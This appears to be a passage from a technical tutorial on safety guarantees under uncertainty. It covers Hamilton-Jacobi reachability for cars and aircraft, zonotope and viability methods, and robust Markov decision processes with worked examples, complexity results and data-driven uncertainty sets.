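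The disturbance's advantage of seeing the control first often makes no difference. CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs* note that state feedback is enough when the control and the disturbance contribute separate terms to the dynamics, as when wind adds to a boat's own velocity. The advantage matters when the two interact. Suppose a fault can reverse the boat's rudder at any moment. An adversary who sees the steering can reverse the rudder whenever the boat turns away from a rock, and so can always drive the boat onto the rock. A helmsman who saw the fault before steering could always avoid it.

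### Reading the safe action from the gradient

Once we have V, finding the safest action takes very little computation:

u*(x) = the action that maximises min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)

For the car, V rises by 1 for each extra metre of distance and falls by v/a for each extra metre per second of speed. Braking at rate b therefore changes V at the rate −v + vb/a. At 20 metres per second with a = 4, the margin V shrinks by 20 metres each second if the car holds its speed and by 10 if it brakes at 2, and it stays constant under full braking. Full braking is therefore the safest action, but a car with V = 20 can safely hold its speed for another second.

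With two aircraft the answer is less obvious. Fix the pilot's own aircraft at the origin, facing along the x axis, and let (x, y) be the relative position of the other one. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the slopes of V with respect to x, y and the relative heading. If the pilot turns at rate a and the other aircraft at rate b, both positive to the left, then the part of ∇V · f that depends on the turns is

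a(p₁y − p₂x − p₃) + bp₃

The pilot should turn left as hard as possible if the bracket is positive and right if it is negative. The worst-case intruder turns right if p₃ is positive and left if it is negative. Nobody has to search over complete flight paths, because V already contains the result. At a kink in V, two actions may be equally good, as when a skier heads straight for a tree, and the controller has to pick one.

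This works throughout the state space because V has useful slopes on both sides of the boundary. An older formulation computes the minimum time in which the adversary can force a failure. That time is constant over the safe region, so it gives a pilot no guidance until the aircraft is in a state where the adversary can force a failure.

### The aircraft test

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a chase between two identical vehicles. In *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, Mitchell (2004) specifies that both vehicles move at a constant speed of 5, can turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time, and count as colliding when they come within 5 units of each other. Describing both vehicles' positions and headings takes six state variables, but only the relative position and heading matter, which leaves three.

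This game has an analytic solution, which makes it a good test. The researchers compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 points on the true one. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3% of a cell. They report similar or better accuracy on other problems with two and three state variables.

Those errors can go either way, however. The numerical scheme is designed to make the boundary as accurate as possible and does not guarantee a cautious one, so failure may be unavoidable even from a state with a small positive value. A designer can sensibly require V to exceed one or two grid cells instead of zero, but this does not prove that the remaining states are safe.

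The researchers applied the method to recorded air traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. They checked about 1,600 pairs of aircraft and report that the method caught every potential conflict, with three false alarms (two in Mitchell's earlier slides). One flagged pair had an aircraft bound for San Francisco and another bound for Los Angeles, and the records show that a controller resolved the conflict by ordering the first to descend. The slides describe looking for such course changes only among the flagged pairs, which helps identify false alarms but is poorly suited to finding conflicts that the method missed.

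### The cost of dimension

A grid with 100 points along each axis needs 100 times as many points for every extra state variable. At four bytes per point, storing V once takes:

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Car approaching a wall | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | Two cars with position and speed along a road | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
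| 6 | Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | Quadcopter with position, tilt and their rates of change | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, because information must not travel more than about one cell per step. Halving the spacing in three dimensions therefore requires eight times as many points and twice as many steps.

Faster hardware helps little, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 points per axis, a computer 100 times faster can handle only one more variable in the same time. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Derajić puts the usual limit in 2026 at roughly five or six, with computation times of seconds to minutes.

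Small problems now take much less time to solve. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve the aircraft problem on a grid of 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds, using a single workstation graphics card. A chase with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds at 51. Weekly and Bayen say that they "only move the constants". If time grew only in proportion to the number of points, a problem with six variables at 51 points per axis would take almost ten minutes, and one copy of V would need 70 gigabytes on a card that has 20.

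Those constants still matter because a robot can redo a calculation that takes milliseconds as its estimate of the wind changes. If the calculation takes minutes, engineers do it once before the mission and have to guess the strongest wind in advance. Weekly and Bayen say the most direct test of their idea would be to try a safety filter in this way on a robot whose disturbances shift during a mission, which they have not yet done.

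Their checks also show how much numerical details can affect the result on coarse grids. In the four-variable chase, their doomed set was about 7% smaller than the one a standard software library computed for the same problem, so some states that the library marked as doomed were marked as safe. Neither program had a bug. They differed in how they handled the edge of the grid and in how much artificial smoothing they used for stability. With both choices aligned, the difference fell to 0.6% or less.

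Designers can also reduce the number of variables. For the aircraft, relative coordinates reduced six variables to three. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split a system into subsystems, compute a set for each and combine the results, which gives the exact answer for some systems. They also report results for a quadcopter model with ten state variables. If a system doesn't split cleanly, a designer can treat some of its variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes it more pessimistic. Neural networks can approximate V for systems with many more variables, but without the same guarantee.

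### Reach-avoid games, zonotopes and viability algorithms

The Hamilton–Jacobi approach can also solve a different problem. Other methods are somewhat less general, but they provide firmer guarantees or handle larger systems.

| Approach | What it can represent | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi, avoid only | Nonlinear systems and sets of any shape, up to about six variables | Safety over the horizon, up to numerical error in either direction |
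| Hamilton–Jacobi, reach-avoid | The same, plus a target | Arrival, and safety until arrival, up to the same error |
| Zonotopes | Linear systems and flat-sided sets, up to about 100 variables | Bounds that are certain to err on the safe side |
| Viability algorithms | Nonlinear and some discontinuous systems, on a grid | Bounds on a chosen side, no finer than the grid |

In a *reach-avoid game*, the controller has to bring the system to a target without entering the failure set on the way. Let ℓ(x) be nonnegative inside the target and negative outside it. In discrete time, the value becomes

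V(x) = min{ h(x), max{ ℓ(x), maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d)) } }

So the state must be safe now, and the system must either be at the target already or be able to continue towards it. Suppose the corridor robot has to reach a charger in cell 4. The robot can stay safe forever from cell 3, but a push at every step can keep it there, so it is not guaranteed to reach the charger. A guarantee of reaching the target safely ends on arrival, so an aircraft may be certain to reach a waypoint safely but then be unable to avoid a mountain just beyond it. If the target is a controlled invariant set, the system can stay safe after it arrives.

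Margellos and Lygeros derive the continuous version and apply it to two aircraft flying in wind, each of which must pass through a given region within a given period while avoiding the other. Here the controller can freeze the state, because reaching the target at any moment is enough. The controller also has the nonanticipative strategy, so it can respond to the current disturbance. That ordering favours the controller and can make the result too optimistic when control and disturbance interact. If the wind just adds to the aircraft's velocity, the order doesn't matter. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, a 2014 extension, allows moving targets and obstacles without significant extra computation.

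A *zonotope* is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre and adding a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each vector in a list. Two vectors in a plane give a parallelogram, and three give a hexagon. A box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but its description as a zonotope needs only a centre and 100 vectors. To add two zonotopes, a computer adds their centres and joins their lists of vectors.

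In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) use zonotopes and related shapes to bound the doomed states of linear systems. They pick one control plan and run the system backwards from the failure set, allowing every disturbance, to find all the states that could fail under that plan. A doomed state could fail under every plan, so they compute bounds for several plans and keep the overlap. Leaving out a plan can only make the result larger, so any state outside it is certainly safe over the horizon. For goals, it is safer to leave states out, so *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) computes sets that may miss some states from which the system can reach its goal but contain none from which it can't.

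On a chase with four state variables, Wetzlinger and Althoff's method took 0.11 seconds, while a Hamilton–Jacobi grid with 35 points per axis took 197 seconds. Weekly and Bayen's times suggest that a modern graphics card can now make the grid method about as fast, but no graphics card can do so for a platoon of 33 trucks with 99 state variables. Wetzlinger and Althoff bounded the doomed set for that platoon over a two-second interval in 70 seconds. With 150 variables, the same calculation exceeded their 100-second limit. They handled up to 2,001 variables when they computed only which states would be in the failure set at one particular moment, but a safety guarantee has to cover the whole interval.

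The main limitation is that the dynamics must be linear. A designer can treat the error from linearising a system as a disturbance, as Wetzlinger and Althoff do for a quadcopter, but must then know a bound on that error. Their reachability bounds also do not generally become exact as the time steps shrink. They assume that the controller commits to a plan before the disturbance responds, which makes the bounds more conservative.

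Viability algorithms keep the nonlinear dynamics and the grid, but track which cells belong to the set instead of solving for a smooth function. Mitchell and colleagues note that such algorithms can guarantee that the error falls on a chosen side of the true boundary, which their own method cannot, and can handle constraints and certain discontinuous dynamics directly. But they locate the boundary only to the nearest cell and don't show which way to steer outside the doomed set. A sharper boundary requires a finer grid, which is hard to do with four or five variables.

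## Robust Markov decision processes

The methods so far guard against every disturbance within a bound and ignore how likely each one is. A *robust MDP* keeps chance in the model but leaves the odds uncertain. It has an uncertainty set 𝒫 in place of known transition probabilities, and the goal is the best worst-case return:

max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) )

In a robust Markov decision process, a planner commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy picks the model in the uncertainty set 𝒫 that gives that policy the lowest return. Grand-Clément credits the first paper on the problem to Satia and Lave (1973). Most of the research came after 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that a Bellman equation solves the problem for a large class of uncertainty sets.

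### Rectangular sets

Uncertainty sets are classified by how far the adversary's choices constrain one another. An uncertainty set 𝒫 is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for every state-action pair, so that 𝒫 is the Cartesian product of sets 𝒫(s,a), one for each pair. It is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose separately for every state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

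Suppose a shopkeeper can place a small or a large order each evening, and the size of the order does not affect customer demand. An (s,a)-rectangular set still lets the adversary choose high demand after a small order and low demand after a large one. An s-rectangular set can require demand to be the same for both orders, but demand could still be low when the shop is fully stocked and high when it has run out, because those are different states. If demand has the same unknown distribution every day, whatever the stock, the true uncertainty set is neither (s,a)-rectangular nor s-rectangular.

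A set of models is s-rectangular if, for any two models in the set, every model that uses the first one's transition probabilities in some states and the second one's in the others also belongs to the set.

### The robust Bellman operator

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the *robust Bellman operator* T is the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. It takes a guess v at the value of each state and returns a better one:

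(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s') [ r(s, a, s') + γv(s') ]

The inner minimum is usually easy to find. Suppose an action has three possible next states with estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values 10, 5 and 0. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the expected value is 7.5. Let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within an *L1 distance* of 0.2 from the estimate, which means that the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 0.2. Any increase needs an equal decrease, so the adversary can move at most 0.1 of probability. The most harmful move is from the best state to the worst, which changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lowers the expected value to 6.5.

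If the radius were 1.4, the adversary could move 0.7. It would take all 0.6 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle state, leaving an expected value of 1. An *L∞* set instead limits the change in each probability. With a limit of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 from the best state to the worst, and the expected value is 5.5. In each case, a computer only has to sort the next states by value and shift probability from the top of the list to the bottom.

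The loss depends on the difference in value between the best and worst next states. A second action with the same probabilities, but next states worth 8, 7 and 6, also has an expected value of 7.5. With an L1 radius of 0.2, its worst-case expected value is 7.3. A robust planner therefore chooses it over the first action, while an ordinary planner ranks the two equally.

T is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose v and w differ by at most δ in every state. For any fixed action and probabilities, the expressions inside the operator then differ by at most γδ, since they average the next-state values and multiply the result by γ. Taking the minimum over p and the maximum over a cannot widen the gap. Hence

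max over s of |(Tv)(s) − (Tw)(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |v(s) − w(s)|

Exactly one function v* therefore satisfies Tv* = v*, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. Under rectangularity, v* solves the original problem because the adversary can combine the separate minima into one model in 𝒫.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

*Robust value iteration* starts with any v and applies T repeatedly. For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running it fast earns 10 a day and breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Running it slowly earns 7 a day and breaks it with a probability between 0 and 0.1. A repair takes a day and costs 15. Let γ be 0.9.

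| Round | Run fast | Run slowly | Value if working | Value if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 | −15 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 13.75 | 13.75 | −6 |
| 3 | 17.04 | 17.60 | 17.60 | −2.63 |
| 4 | 20.38 | 21.02 | 21.02 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 51.20 | 51.83 | 51.83 | 31.65 |

In round 2, for example, the adversary sets the chance of a breakdown at fast speed to 0.3, so running fast is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) = 12.25. From then on the robust choice is to run slowly. An owner who plans with the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.2 and 0.05, would run the machine fast. If the midpoints are right, this returns 61.9, compared with 60.5 for the robust policy. In the worst case, always running fast returns only 46.9, which is 5 less than the robust policy.

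Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing it tenfold takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément also gives a stopping rule. If a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), every value is within ε of the correct one, and the policy chosen using those values is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal. At γ = 0.9, values accurate to 0.01 give a policy within 0.18 of optimal.

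*Robust policy iteration* alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy in every state and switching to the actions that look best under those values. The policy "always run fast" has a worst-case value of 46.85 for a working machine and 27.17 for a broken one. Under these values, running slowly for a day is worth 47.39, so the policy changes. The new policy has a value of 51.83, and the algorithm stops because no switch improves on it. Value iteration needs about 60 rounds to get within 0.1 of the same value.

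Each round of policy iteration takes more computation, however, because finding the worst case for a fixed policy requires solving another MDP. In that MDP, the adversary chooses among the permitted transition probabilities, and its reward is the planner's loss. Since the best policy in an ordinary MDP needs no memory, the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities over time. The guarantee therefore also covers a machine whose breakdown rate drifts within its range.

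### Why randomising can help

For s-rectangular sets the planner may do better by choosing at random, so the operator has to consider every distribution π(s) over actions:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of ( min over P(s) in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(s, a) Σ P(s, a, s') [ r(s, a, s') + γv(s') ] )

This is still a contraction, by the same argument. If the uncertainty set is also closed and convex (so that any mixture of two permitted models is permitted), some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. Value iteration and policy iteration then work as before.

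Grand-Clément has an example that we can picture as an angler choosing between two lakes. The fish are in the north lake with probability p and otherwise in the south lake, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. Each trip takes two days, and a catch pays 1 on the second. If the angler succeeds with probability q on every trip, the return is

γq + γ³q + γ⁵q + … = γq / (1 − γ²)

An angler who always goes north has a worst-case return of 0, because p may be 0, and so does one who always goes south, because p may be 1. But an angler who flips a fair coin before each trip succeeds half the time whatever p is, which gives a return of γ/(2(1 − γ²)), or about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. No policy can guarantee more, since every policy has that return when p = 1/2.

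An (s,a)-rectangular set would let the adversary choose the probabilities for the two lakes separately. The fish could then be in neither lake, so every policy would have a worst-case return of 0.

The example also shows that a policy that is optimal for the worst-case model may not be robust. The worst-case model here is p = 1/2, where "always go north" is as good as any other policy, but that policy can earn nothing for other values of p.

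Suppose now that p must be either 0 or 1, so that all the fish stay in one lake for good. The angler can flip a coin once, see whether there is a catch, and know where to go from then on. This guarantees about 4.29 at γ = 0.9. The set {0, 1} is s-rectangular but not convex, and the best policy needs memory. Adding the values in between removes the advantage of memory, because the angler can learn nothing at p = 1/2. Awkwardly, the worst-case standard then still counts an angler as optimal who has caught fish only in the north lake for a hundred trips and keeps flipping the coin.

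Linking the actions can also help in less extreme cases. Suppose a state has two actions, each with the probabilities and next-state values of the earlier example (an expected value of 7.5). If each has its own L1 radius of 0.2, both have a worst case of 6.5. If they share a total of 0.2, a planner who flips a coin to choose between them can guarantee an expected value of 7, because the adversary cannot lower both actions to 6.5 and the planner uses each only half the time.

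Randomising actions does not help meet a requirement never to fail. A tightrope walker who must lean before she feels the gust can survive half the time by choosing a direction at random, but she can still fall, so a safe set must exclude her state.

### The game behind the model

Robust MDPs are closely related to *stochastic games*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the games relevant here, two players influence both the rewards and the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Satia and Lave already noticed the similarity.

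An (s,a)-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the players take turns. The planner sees state s and picks action a. The adversary sees both and picks a distribution from 𝒫(s,a), from which the next state is drawn. One step of the MDP becomes two moves of the game, so each move has a discount factor of √γ. Because the adversary sees the planner's action before responding, the planner gains nothing by randomizing its actions.

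An s-rectangular problem with a convex set corresponds to a game in which both players move at once, as in a penalty kick. The goalkeeper may know how often the striker shoots left but has to dive before seeing the shot, so the striker should randomise.

Players in a stochastic game can remember the full history and randomise their moves, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP picks one model at the start. Under the usual assumptions, this difference has no effect with discounted returns, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. It can matter for the long-run average reward. A game with simultaneous moves still has a well-defined average-reward value, but the players may need to react to each other's past moves, which the adversary in a robust MDP cannot do. Grand-Clément warns that results about such games do not carry over directly to robust MDPs.

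### When one unknown affects several states

A Bellman equation can give the wrong answer when the same unknown parameter affects more than one state. In an adaptation of another of Grand-Clément's examples, a street trader's employer tosses a coin to send her to the beach or the city for the day. The chance of rain, p, is the same in both places and can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At the beach she sells ice cream, which earns 1 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. In the city she can stay at home and earn 0, or sell umbrellas and earn 1 if it rains but lose 1 if it is dry.

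If she knew she was going to the city, the best worst-case choice would be to stay at home. But before the coin toss, the best plan is to sell umbrellas in the city with probability 1/2. Her expected income is then

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever the chance of rain. Umbrellas pay off in just the weather that ruins ice cream sales. The best action in the city thus depends on the chance that she might have gone somewhere else. A Bellman equation cannot represent this, because it works out the best action in each state separately. It would assume rain at the beach and a dry day in the city, and report a guaranteed income of 0.

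Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in time polynomial in their size. They also showed that every optimal policy may need both randomness and memory.

One proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a map of n cities joined by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, makes no choices, and earns 1 at each step she is there. The adversary chooses the probability of each road to minimize her total discounted reward. The probabilities out of each city must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities into it. This rule implies that she gets back home after at most n steps on average. For a given average, discounting makes her total higher if the time between visits varies. Her total is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ),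 or about 1.54 for ten cities at γ = 0.9, and it equals this bound only if she comes home after exactly n steps every time.

The adversary can reach that figure only if some route visits every city exactly once and returns home. Computing the worst-case return is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. The difficulty arises because the rule about incoming probabilities links the roads out of different cities. Without that rule, the uncertainty set would be rectangular and value iteration would find the worst case.

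### How far rectangularity can be relaxed

Might some broader class of sets still allow a Bellman equation? Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the answer is essentially no. If the equation is to give the right worst-case return whatever the rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, the set must be s-rectangular or (s,a)-rectangular. (More exactly, its convex hull must be, since adding a model that is never the worst one changes nothing.)

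Their argument rests on a property they call *simultaneous solvability*. The equation finds the worst probabilities for each state separately, so it is correct only if a single model in the set is the worst for all states. The trader's problem lacks this property because rain is worst at the beach and dry weather is worst in the city. A convex set that has this property for every reward function must contain all the hybrids of its members, and is therefore s-rectangular.

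Some other sets work if rewards depend only on the current state and action. In one such model, the transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few unknown distributions. But Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that in these cases there is always a rectangular set with the same worst-case values, so the broader model does not change how a policy is assessed.

Grand-Clément's 2026 notes also give a version of this limit that is not stated in terms of Bellman equations. It requires only that, for any rewards and discount factor, some policy be optimal from every starting distribution. Among closed convex uncertainty sets, only s-rectangular ones guarantee this. If the policy must also be deterministic, the convex hull of the uncertainty set must be (s,a)-rectangular.

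These theorems apply to methods that must work for every reward function. A designer usually has just one reward function, and a non-rectangular uncertainty set may be tractable for that problem, or at least allow a good approximation.

Trying can be well worthwhile, because rectangularity can make the worst case far too pessimistic. Suppose a nurse works at one of two clinics and earns a bonus of 1 whenever the rota keeps her at the same clinic for another day. The rota sends her to clinic A with an unknown probability λ, wherever she worked the day before. At γ = 0.9, her return is at least 4.99 for every fixed λ. A rectangular set allows λ to be 0 when she is at A and 1 when she is at B, so in the worst case she changes clinics every day and her return is 0. The drone example had the same problem, because the drone's mass could jump from one instant to the next.

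### Running time

The time required to solve a robust MDP depends on how long each application of the operator takes and how many rounds the algorithm runs.

For (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets with n next states, the sorting method takes O(n log n) time, while a general linear programming solver takes about O(n³·⁵ L) time, where L is the number of digits in the input. The s-rectangular operator is harder to compute because it requires finding the best random mixture of actions. Wiesemann and colleagues computed it with commercial solvers, which suit only small problems.

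Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, found a much faster method for the case where the actions in a state share a total budget for deviations from the estimated probabilities. Instead of searching for a mixture, they solve a simpler problem for each action separately, finding the smallest deviation that would lower its value to a given level. In the example with two identical actions and a shared budget of 0.2, lowering one action's value from 7.5 to 7 requires moving 0.05 of probability, an L1 change of 0.1. Lowering both to 7 uses the whole budget, so 7 is the worst case. Lowering both to 6.9 would require 0.24, which exceeds the budget.

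With this approach, Ho and colleagues solve robust MDPs several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver, for budgets based on L1 distance, L2 distance and measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The running time is often only a logarithmic factor above that of solving an ordinary MDP. They also discuss an earlier shortcut that is nearly as fast as solving an ordinary MDP but lets the adversary's "probabilities" be negative or fail to add up to 1. Its policies can be too cautious because they guard against impossible models.

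Value iteration gives only an approximate answer, so theorists study how many rounds policy iteration needs to find the exact one. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved that policy iteration is *strongly polynomial* for (s,a)-rectangular L∞ sets and a fixed discount factor. This means that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have.

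An earlier paper claimed, without proof, that a polynomial bound follows from a theorem about turn-based games. Asadi and colleagues explain why the theorem doesn't imply this bound. The known conversion to a game gives the adversary one action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and an L∞ set with 20 possible next states can have 184,756 corners. Their own proof tracks how policy iteration moves probability between states and relies on a new combinatorial theorem about sums and differences of numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind, later proved a stronger version of that theorem.

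Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, cover any uncertainty set given as a list of linear inequalities, which includes L1 and L∞ sets. For (s,a)-rectangular sets of this kind, they show that policy evaluation takes polynomial time, as does policy iteration if the discount factor is fixed. Unlike the result for L∞ sets, this bound may depend on the number of digits in the input.

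The condition that the discount factor is fixed is important. For ordinary MDPs, Suilen and Pérez quote a bound on the rounds of policy iteration that grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With 10 states and 2 actions, the bound is 6,910 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 92,110 at γ = 0.99. The machine example took two rounds. They also show that a polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every discount factor would solve *parity games* in polynomial time. These are two-player games on graphs for which the best known algorithms are slower than polynomial.

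For s-rectangular sets, the best upper bound they give on the complexity of deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. The exact answer can also involve irrational numbers. Grand-Clément describes a robust MDP with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2 in which the only optimal policy that ignores the past takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. This hardly matters in practice, because value iteration can get as close to the exact answer as the designer likes.

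## Choosing the uncertainty set and shrinking it with data

Algorithms for robust MDPs take the uncertainty set as given, and their guarantees cover only the models in it. A shopkeeper who wants a guarantee about next month's actual sales therefore also needs reason to believe that the set contains the true model.

### From a record of visits to a guarantee

The set that Wiesemann and colleagues derive from past observations provides these grounds because it is a *confidence region*, which contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β. When it does, every policy's true return is at least its worst-case return over the region, because the true model is in the region. The planner can therefore compare any number of policies using the same region. A planner who instead picks the policy with the highest return estimated from the data will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

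The probability refers to the data. With β = 0.05, at least 95% of possible histories lead to a region that contains the truth. If a shopkeeper's records cover a very unusual month and her region misses the truth, she can't tell this from the region itself.

For finite MDPs there is a simple formula. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, surround the observed frequencies for each state-action pair with an L1 ball. If the record has N visits to the pair and m states can follow it, the ball contains the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ when its radius is

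√( (2/N) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2)/δ ) )

The term 2ᵐ − 2 is the number of possible groups of next states, excluding the empty group and the full group. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such group. For one group, the chance of an error of ε/2 or more in a given direction is at most exp(−Nε²/2), and adding this bound over all the groups gives the formula.

With five possible next states and δ = 0.05, 100 visits give a radius of about 0.36 and 10,000 visits about 0.036. Halving the radius takes four times as many visits. With only three visits, the radius is above 2, the largest possible L1 distance between two distributions, so the ball contains every distribution over the next states.

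The earlier action has estimated probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of reaching states worth 10, 5 and 0, so its estimated value is 7.5. With 100 visits, the radius is 0.31 and the worst-case value is 5.95. With 10,000 visits, the worst-case value rises to 7.35.

Chow and colleagues set m to the total number of states, which requires no knowledge of which transitions are possible. In an MDP with 50 states, this gives a radius of 0.87 after 100 visits. If the designer knows that only five states can follow each action, the same data give a radius of 0.36.

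A guarantee about a whole policy also requires every ball to contain its true distribution simultaneously. With 200 state-action pairs and a 5% chance of error for each, as many as ten balls could miss on average. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% by 200, since the chance that at least one ball misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. At 100 visits per pair, this raises the radius from 0.36 to 0.48, and reducing it to 0.36 again takes about 183 visits per pair. Because the radius depends on the number of pairs only through a logarithm, 291 visits per pair would be enough for a radius of 0.36 even with 200,000 pairs, although the total would be 58 million visits.

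### Why worst-case policies are often too cautious

In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) call robust policies very conservative by design, especially when the uncertainty set is large and rectangular. The possible causes of this conservatism are worth separating because shrinking the set does not fix all of them.

The set may be larger than the data justify, because the formula above has to hold for every distribution and so is loose for most of them. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 95% of samples of 100 visits have an L1 error below about 0.2. A ball of that radius would give a worst-case value of 6.5 instead of 5.95.

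A rectangular set also adds caution because it allows the worst case in every state at once. Suppose a delivery route has 100 legs, each with its own record of 100 trips. Every record gives a 30% chance of delay, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The rectangular worst case is 39 expected delays, and widening the margins to cover all the legs at once would raise it further. But if the errors in the 100 estimates are independent, most of them cancel, and a 95% interval for the expected number of delays is only about 29 to 31. Errors can instead share a cause, like the rain in the street trader's problem, and a rectangular set does not account for that either.

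The remaining cause is that the adversary can change the model at every step. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of an aircraft controller that has to work for a range of masses and geometries. The designer doesn't know which aircraft the controller will fly, but an aircraft's geometry does not change between control steps. They call a model *static* if it stays the same throughout and *dynamic* if it can change at each step. Reachability analysis has the same problem when it assumes a dynamic adversary, which is why Mitchell and colleagues warned that their method may be too pessimistic for parameters that are constant or change slowly.

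The gap is sometimes zero. For the car approaching a wall, the weakest permitted brakes are the worst case at every distance and speed, so an adversary who can vary them does no more harm than one who can't. For the drone, a high mass is worst while climbing and a low mass is worst while sinking, so an adversary who can vary the mass does more harm. A designer can check for a zero gap by asking whether the worst parameter value is the same in every state.

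### Fixed and changing models

Independence between states and change over time are different freedoms, but either one can be enough to ruin the guarantee. Recall the nurse who earns a bonus for staying at the same clinic, and whom the rota sends to clinic A with unknown probability λ. Her worst-case returns at γ = 0.9 are:

| | λ never changes | λ can change every day |
|---|---|---|
| Same λ at both clinics | 4.99 | 0 |
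| Separate λ for each clinic | 0 | 0 |

The top-right entry comes from an example in Grand-Clément's notes. The adversary has to use the same λ at both clinics, but it knows that she starts at A. It alternates λ between 0 and 1 each day, starting with 0, so she moves every day.

Grand-Clément shows that the two freedoms are often equivalent. Suppose the adversary can change the model at every step, after seeing the current state. Then the worst-case return of any policy that depends only on the current state equals its worst-case return over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original set. If the adversary also sees the action first, the same holds with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set. Linking the states therefore doesn't improve the worst case of such a policy if the model can vary in this way. Conversely, with a rectangular set, requiring the model to stay fixed doesn't improve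 it either. To benefit from knowing that a parameter is constant, the designer has to remove both freedoms.

A changing model also makes learning useless. When all the fish stayed in one lake permanently, the angler could guarantee a return of 4.29 because he learned on the first trip which lake it was. If the fish can move before every trip, past catches don't show where they are now, and the guarantee falls to 2.37.

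Learning can matter just as much for safety. A helmsman whose rudder may reverse at any moment has no sure way to avoid a rock. If the rudder is instead permanently connected backwards, he can discover this with a small test turn in open water and steer correctly from then on. The standard reachability calculation treats both cases as if the rudder could reverse at any moment.

The assumption of a fixed model may be false, since brakes wear and customers' habits change. It also makes computation harder, since the best policy against a fixed model may need memory, and Zouitine and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard.

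The algorithm therefore considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, and searches for the worst model iteratively. It starts with one model and solves it as an ordinary MDP. It then looks for the model in the uncertainty set that is worst for the resulting policy, solves that one too, and adds it to a list. The next candidate policy picks the action with the best value under the least favourable model on the list. The search ends when the candidate's return under its worst model matches the return predicted from the list. Because each model is solved as an ordinary MDP, a designer can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and a version with neural networks was competitive with the best robust methods on standard benchmarks. But the algorithm can converge to the wrong values, and finding the worst model is itself a hard search problem. If the search misses that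 model, the reported worst case is too optimistic.

### Sets that rule out implausible combinations

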